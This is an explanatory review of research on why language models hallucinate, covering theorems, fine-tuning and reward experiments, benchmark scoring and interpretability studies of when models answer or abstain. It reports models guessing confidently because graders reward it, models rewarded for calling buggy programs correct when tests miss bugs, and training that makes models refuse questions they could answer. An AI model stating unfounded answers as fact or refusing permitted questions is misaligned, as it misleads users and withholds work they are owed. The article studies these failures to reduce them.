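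A small change to the correct answers makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to question n now differs from the answers of the first n models on the list, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

The weakness of this argument is that Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers to contradict the models, whereas real facts, such as people's birthdays, are not chosen that way. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but a model that hallucinates in some invented world could still correctly answer every question people ask in the real one.

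Xu and colleagues name real tasks that exceed what models can compute. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two characters, and for a length of 50 there are more than a quadrillion. But they acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computing power. Recalling what PGGB stands for takes very little computing, so the theorem can't explain why three chatbots got it wrong.

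Their result also has exceptions that matter in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or other outside source, because it receives information beyond its training examples. They also concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, under which "I don't know" differs from the correct output and so counts as a hallucination.

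*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) builds on the same kind of proof and calls hallucination a limit that no present architecture or amount of scale can overcome. It argues that for some queries, a model must either refuse, and so be incomplete, or hallucinate. This shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods, since a model could refuse those queries, as many users would want.

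A different reply accepts the theorem but questions its importance. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose someone picks a whole number, with a chance of 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 10, but the chance of picking a number greater than 10 is 1 in 1,024. A model could likewise fail on infinitely many questions that, even taken together, people hardly ever ask.

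Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. They assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, but not that the correct answers follow any pattern.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a simple algorithm that memorizes question–answer pairs and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't memorized. It can need an enormous amount of data, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover every string a user might type. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They show that no other algorithm can do much better without further assumptions.

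So their theorem gives no reason to expect that real models will soon stop hallucinating. But it does undercut the use of diagonalization to justify pessimism about real models, because it implies that if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. Their result is compatible with the birthday theorem, since a model with unlimited data would eventually see nearly every birthday that users ask about, while real training sets contain far fewer.

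Abstaining is a more practical way to avoid hallucination than unlimited data. OpenAI's preprint describes a simple system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates, but it is useless for most of what people want from a chatbot. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

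### What the proofs leave open

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues cover missing facts better than faulty prompts. The version that includes prompts assumes that training examples resemble ideal dialogues, with questions from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, but don't calculate how many. The preprint also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said, such as whether "phone" means a mobile or a landline.

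The proof also doesn't cover prompts with false premises. Kalai and Vempala mention a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no list of names could complete truthfully. A pretrained model is unlikely to stop and admit that it doesn't know, because few documents in its training text do that. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, since a system could check its answers against the document and discard any that contradict it.

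The largest gap concerns post-training. The minimum error rate applies to models with a small δ. Pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards imitation of text, but post-training optimizes for other goals. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should be poorly calibrated in their sense after post-training, because it should abstain where the training text would have stated a fact. In the GPT-4 chart, calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred responses. The chart covers only one model on multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence that losing calibration reduces hallucination.

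Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that hallucination is unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting because of the model's tendency to produce statements that aren't in the training data, which they call innovation. A model that hallucinates must be innovating, because all the training statements are true. Conversely, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because unseen statements are rarely true and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. More training data won't eliminate hallucination while the model keeps innovating.

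The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model can produce a new statement and be right. For arbitrary facts, a model can avoid wrong guesses by repeating what it has seen or declining to answer, but being miscalibrated in some other way won't help.

The direction of miscalibration also matters in experiments. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Miao and Kearns gave some training examples extra weight, which shifted probability toward facts the model had seen and cut hallucinations by up to 40%. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single training example, also causes miscalibration, but it can shift probability toward unseen statements and increase hallucination.

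These theorems don't rule out training a model to abstain when asked about birthdays it has never seen. Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends on what developers reward, and Kalai and colleagues prove separately that guessing always beats abstaining when graders mark answers only right or wrong.

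## Training experiments and grading: why the problem persists

The theorems predict that a model hallucinates more when more of its training examples state facts that appear only once in the data. Testing this requires controlling how often each fact appears. Outsiders can do that by training small models on simple records, but they can't do it for a commercial chatbot.

### Changing how often facts appear

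In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in the journal PNAS in February 2026), Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate by repeating some records more than others. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and false ones counted as hallucinations. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

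The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate if the model is miscalibrated, and these models became less calibrated as singletons increased. A bigram model also picks the year based only on the genre, so it can attach one film's year to another film. Some of the hallucinations may come from this limitation rather than from missing facts.

The second experiment used transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Miao and Kearns invented 10,000 biographies with details such as birth date, home town and employer. They then fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, meaning they continued the models' training on this smaller, chosen set of examples. Again, lower singleton rates led to fewer hallucinations.

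The researchers then kept the singleton rate at about 28% and deliberately made the smallest model, T5-Small, less calibrated by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

That 40% figure may not apply to chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The theory doesn't explain this difference. PNAS lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem.

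### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also cause hallucinations. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining encourages it to hallucinate. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) cites their paper among several that identify such fine-tuning as a key cause of hallucination. When a fine-tuning example gives the right answer to a question the model can't answer, training rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for, so it may learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

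Removing unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data isn't enough to fix the problem. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested this on Llama 3.2-3B and found that fine-tuning only on familiar facts gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three question sets. Neither version could decline to answer, so lower accuracy meant more wrong answers.

An early alternative was to keep those questions and teach the model to express doubt about them. *R-Tuning* (2023) reports that a LLaMA-7B model trained this way declined 97% of the unanswerable questions in the FalseQA set. An ordinarily fine-tuned version declined 18%, even though its prompt allowed it to refuse. However, a model that declined every question would have scored 100%, so this test can't show how many correct answers the model loses through this training.

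*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* measured that drawback and proposed a more gradual method. The method samples five answers to each training question and gives more weight to examples with more correct answers. If none is correct, it adds a marker meaning "I don't know" to the end of the training answer. The published rates imply the following results per 100 questions from HaluEval, a general-knowledge set.

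| Fine-tuning method | Right, no warning | Right, with warning | Wrong, with warning | Wrong, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| R-Tuning | 15 | 15 | 62 | 7 |
| Knowledge-weighted | 26 | 3 | 40 | 31 |

The newer method puts warnings on far fewer right answers, but it also leaves 31 wrong answers without a warning, compared with 7 for R-Tuning. Of the answers without a warning, 54% are wrong under the newer method and 33% under R-Tuning. The newer method is better for someone who wants more usable answers, but someone who must avoid unnoticed errors is better off with R-Tuning.

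### Why guessing wins

These methods reduce hallucination, so why does the problem persist? Kalai and colleagues argue that developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes. Some response must earn the point, so the probabilities of being right must add up to at least one across all possible responses. If the number of responses is finite, at least one must have a probability above zero, and giving it has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero. For example, someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date.

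If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). The score is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), called the confidence threshold. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini illustrate the incentive to guess. GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%), but o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

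GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. But its wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered only about one in eleven of the questions it had previously skipped, so most of those abstentions were sensible.

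Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points on that scale, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. OpenAI's guidelines for its own models, by contrast, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

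The review dates from mid-2025, and newer tests such as AA-Omniscience subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few such tests will be enough while most prominent tests reward guessing.

In a test of a simple remedy on SimpleQA, four models each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost accuracy. A developer who compares versions by accuracy alone would reject the remedy. The experiment doesn't show how often developers have rejected such remedies for this reason.

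### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Training can create the same incentive more directly than a leaderboard does. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model typically generates several answers to each question, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring. The right/wrong reward gave +1 to right answers and −1 to everything else, including "I don't know". An abstention could never score above the average for its question, so training did not favour it. The three-way reward gave +1 to right answers, 0 to abstentions and −1 to wrong answers, so an abstention scored higher than a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with R-Tuning for comparison.

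| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |

The right/wrong reward eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by about 60%, and the model trained with it gave only one fewer right answer per 100 questions than the original model, and about six fewer than the right/wrong version. R-Tuning abstained almost as often as the three-way model, but the share of its answers that were wrong was no lower than if the original model had skipped questions at random. The loss of right answers varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

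*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two kinds of reward, using three models and two question sets. In all six comparisons, the models trained with a penalty for errors did better on a test that penalized errors.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, similarly found that training on mathematics made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions that can't be answered. In one, the model had to find which number someone had erased from a series of consecutive numbers, without being told where the series began. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After standard training, three of the models declined at most 9% of the questions in any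 of three sets of unanswerable questions, and the fourth declined at most 16%.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, made the three larger models abstain again. They declined between 70% and 99% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones unrelated to mathematics. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered most of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems but stayed at 72% on the harder MATH-500 set.

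According to *KARL* (2026), standard reinforcement learning with checkable answers generally tends to make models abstain less. But training for reasoning doesn't have to have this effect. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, yet GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on almost none. The experiments with different rewards suggest that the reward for "I don't know" during training affects abstention more than learning to reason does.

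### When models abstain too much

If rewarding models only for correct answers teaches them to guess, developers could penalize errors. But a penalty can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how penalizing wrong answers can make a model refuse even easy questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and a refusal scores zero. A model that would get 60% of questions right averages −0.6 points per question if it answers everything and zero if it refuses everything. The best policy is to answer only questions where the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. But if training mainly adjusts a general tendency to answer, it lowers that tendency for all questions, including the easy ones.

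The model may then get stuck refusing. Each adjustment is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so training can barely correct a model that almost always refuses. Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but the effect of that penalty shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.6 towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

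Che and colleagues' proof applies to a simplified model and doesn't fully cover an ordinary transformer. But in their experiments, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model began to recover late in training, though they ran that experiment only once.

Rewarding a model for abstaining carries a similar risk. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model whose answers to grade-school maths problems were right 70% of the time, so trying a problem earned on average 0.7 times the reward for a right answer. They predicted that the model would keep answering if trying earned more than saying "I don't know", and otherwise stop answering almost entirely. Across their experiments on maths, code and logic, no model gave up when trying earned more. Some models also kept trying when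 it earned slightly less, because they improved quickly enough during training.

Carefully designed rewards for abstaining seem to avoid the worst of this. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention only when none of the model's sampled attempts at a question is right. Its measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, and the models still answered 86–91% of questions on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses in performance, especially in larger models.

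Another solution is to let the model answer every question and use a separate step to decide whether to show the answer. Terven and colleagues compared both approaches in Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 trivia questions and confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45 |
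| Best version after reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 22 |
| Separate answer selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26 |

The selector beat reinforcement learning on all three measures, but both methods lost many right answers. The true error rates are probably lower, because the grading required exact wording, and a partial human review found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. The selector worked poorly on NQ-Open, a different question set. It released answers to only 9.5% of its questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong, so refusing every question would have scored better.

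Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, help explain why a separate step can do so well. They took models trained with the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues and compared them to models without that training, whose least certain answers they withheld so that both answered the same share of questions. When they measured uncertainty by semantic entropy, the original model got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong, compared with 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined to answer. The trained models still made fewer errors, mainly because training had improved their answers. Much of the information needed to decide when to abstain was therefore available before any abstention training.

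Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a filter based on each network's internal activity. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower with the filter than with the three-way reward, although the three-way reward did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. Right/wrong rewards are therefore less of a problem if something other than the model determines which answers users see. But accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the filter had to be refitted afterwards.

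### Raters, hidden errors and overconfidence

Benchmarks encourage models to answer when they are uncertain, and training on human preferences may do the same. Developers train models on people's judgments of which response is better, and people may prefer a full answer to "I don't know". The WildBench instructions are consistent with that preference, since they rate an unhelpful response below a fair one with errors. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. This evidence is about grading, though, and doesn't establish what users prefer.

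Graders also can't penalize errors they don't notice, and a larger penalty for detected errors wouldn't change that. Bottman and Oblomkov give the example of a model judging whether a program is correct. Tests can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none, so a model graded by tests gets rewarded for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

People also miss some hallucinations when they check answers. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,728 examples with images, separating hallucinations that people readily notice from those they struggle to identify. They trained models with larger penalties for errors on questions where people were worse at checking answers. On the questions with hard-to-notice hallucinations, these models were 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points more accurate than models trained for accuracy alone. The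 models interpret images, so the result may not hold for text-only questions.

The incentive argument also applies to raters and faulty checkers, because they too can reward wrong answers. Confident errors are harder to explain this way, since a penalty should discourage only answers the model considers too likely to be wrong. Under Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Yet after training with this reward, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 24% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and about two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

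Larger models have the same problem. When Kalai and colleagues stated in the question a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The scores don't show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right or had usable signs of doubt and answered anyway.

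## Studies of network internals: how a model comes to answer or abstain

Researchers have found signs of uncertainty inside several models that go on to answer anyway. It is less clear how much these signs influence the answer.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

While a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Each of the model's 26 layers adds to the numbers in each list. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and blocks called MLPs transform each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token.

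The simplest way to read a model's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier, on them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on, yet the model makes up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. Another internal signal separated famous real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, so strange spellings may not fully explain the probe's success.

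A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test what causes a response, researchers usually work with features, which are patterns in the activations that each tend to occur with one concept. A sparse autoencoder finds these patterns by rebuilding each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In a method called steering, researchers can then add a multiple of one pattern, *d*, to the activations, *x*, giving *x* + α*d*, and see whether the response changes.

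### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model recognizes a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found one feature that responds mainly to known names and another that responds mainly to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activates the known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-name feature.

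They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all the questions. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering. Steering could also make the model decline a question about a famous player, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact.

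The unknown-name feature may also affect recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the feature reduced their attention to known names too. But when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model, which had 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

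One example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive. Batkin's name also activates unfamiliar-name features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Other features push the model to name a sport, but they are too weak to override that group. With Michael Jordan, known-name and known-answer features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated those known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

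This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study and whose name did not activate the known-answer features.

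The Karpathy case is a single example, and the researchers chose cases where their method worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some tests also contradicted their account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal levels.

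### Whether models normally use these features

If steering works only at extreme strengths, it may change behaviour in ways that never happen in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. At the original strength, steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature to a high value within its normal range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

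They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the unknown-name feature's value from one to the other. This reproduced only 12% of the difference in abstention, which again could be due to chance. The test can detect real effects, because setting a separate instruction-refusal feature to a normal value raised refusals by 29 points.

The single features therefore seem to play a small part in whether the model answers or abstains. A broader pattern, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names, had a larger effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern's value from unknown names to known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. But resetting it on unknown names removed only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

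Galeone and colleagues also found a gap between detecting an invented name and declining to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern that best revealed invented names was almost unrelated to the one that produced refusals, and adding one version of the detection pattern made the model fabricate more. Adding a mixture of the two patterns raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with plausible inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, and caused only one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. These samples are small, but the result suggests that the model had information it wasn't using.

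### The commit–abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why a model answers despite such information. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their questions came from KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the supplied passage may lack the answer; and MuSiQue, whose unanswerable questions come with a necessary document missing. Unlike the work on names, which mostly covers missing facts, this study covers unanswerable questions.

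Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a score to every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A positive difference, or margin, indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the full response was an answer or an abstention 97.6% of the time.

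The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Even so, the models favoured answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The margin is nearly a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLPs. To find the ones that matter, the researchers gave each promising component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they added pressure to turn every dial up, and in a separate run they added pressure to turn every dial down. Components that stayed on despite the downward pressure are "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off despite the upward pressure are "abstention-promoting".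 Together they form the commit–abstain circuit, which contained between 2% and 12% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The push towards answering builds through about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model goes on to decline. The remaining layers turn sharply towards abstaining when the model correctly declines an unanswerable question, but keep pushing towards an answer when it wrongly answers one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the signals for abstaining arrive late and are too weak to reverse the earlier push.

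To test this, they strengthened each type of component. They also trained a small separate classifier to determine from the circuit whether the model should answer. The table gives average rates on questions held back for testing.

| Version | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
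| Abstention-promoting components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate classifier | about 25% | 12.7% |

Tripling the strength of either the commitment-promoting or the abstention-promoting components mostly reduced one mistake while increasing the other: wrongful abstention or answering unanswerable questions. At far greater strengths, the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but the abstention-promoting ones could not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the signals for abstaining are weaker than those for answering.

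However, removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often. It switched 31.7% of test questions from abstention to an answer and only 3.4% from an answer to abstention. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushes towards abstention only on unanswerable questions fits that definition, so removing the components with this label may also remove part of the signal for abstaining. The account of an early push and a late correction is probably too simple.

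The classifier is better evidence that models fail to use information they have. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margins. But the original classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from learning what these question sets count as unanswerable. The gain shrank to about 7 points on two question sets that the classifier had not trained on. Most of the improvement on the original sets came from fewer needless abstentions, while answers to unanswerable questions fell by only about 5 points.

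Answering an "unanswerable" question isn't always a hallucination, either. In one example, the passage is about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament. Ministral 3B was asked whose key figures were returned and replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This counts as a failure to abstain in the study, although the reply agrees with the passage and corrects the mistake in the question.

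### Which response is the default

The circuit study supports the view that a model can detect a problem and still answer, but it differs from Anthropic's account of whether a model initially tends to answer or decline. Anthropic found that the chat format favours declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that a familiar name suppresses this tendency. In the ten open models, the circuit study found that a tendency to answer builds up first.

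Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found something closer to the second pattern in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model short puzzles. In one, the model is told only that a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and that it isn't in the white one, then asked whether it is in the blue one. A broad set of features supported a confident answer by default, while a small set produced words such as "might". When the researchers suppressed 20 of these uncertainty features, the model stopped expressing uncertainty even where it had done so correctly.

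These studies used different models and kinds of question, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Small open models also differ from one another. Galeone and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about invented things in their test, while Gemma 2 2B answered most of them. Claude's pickleball answer suggests that whether a model answers or declines by default depends on post-training, since Claude guessed as soon as the chat format was removed.

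### What this means for uncertainty and instructions

Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model hallucinates, since the model could decline to answer. In the Karpathy example, the model processed a familiar name as if it were a known answer, so its internal signals gave too little warning. In the Norlandia example, Gemma had a clear internal signal that something was wrong but usually answered anyway. A model told to abstain when unsure would therefore have a stronger signal to act on in a case like Norlandia.

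A model can also be uncertain without sounding uncertain. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single feature controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that this feature is only moderately correlated with how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Adjusting the feature cut confident hallucinations in short answers by about 30%.

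Some hallucinations may have more to do with a model's tendency to go along with the prompt than with its uncertainty. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying neurons associated with hallucination made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context and flatter users. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that the earlier study did not directly measure whether the same neurons are involved across tasks.

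None of these studies examined a frontier model of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but most of the other models were much smaller. The experiments also mainly used short questions, and Mazzaccara and colleagues switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped it detect its mistake. Researchers have begun to study longer responses. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, trains probes to flag invented names in them.

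If answering and abstaining compete inside the network, an instruction could shift the model from one to the other without adding any knowledge. This would fit the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, which almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit. But the studies of network internals changed activations directly and did not trace how an instruction changes them. Even when Mazzaccara and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "I don't know" if the answer could not be determined, it gave a definite answer to 27% of the puzzles that had none. Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 30 of those 82 errors, so the network could abstain in some cases where the instruction alone had not been enough.

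## Measurements of outputs: how well uncertainty identifies false answers

Outsiders can't read the activations of a commercial chatbot, but they can measure its answers. Token probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, and the model's stated confidence all help to some extent to tell wrong answers from right ones, as we would expect if false answers tend to come with uncertainty. But they miss many of the errors a model makes confidently.

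### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on models such as LLaMA 2 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In one of their examples, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the prompt was identical.

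The method asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. A second language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescaling the totals so that they sum to one, gives *P(c)*, the estimated probability of meaning *c*. The semantic entropy is

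SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

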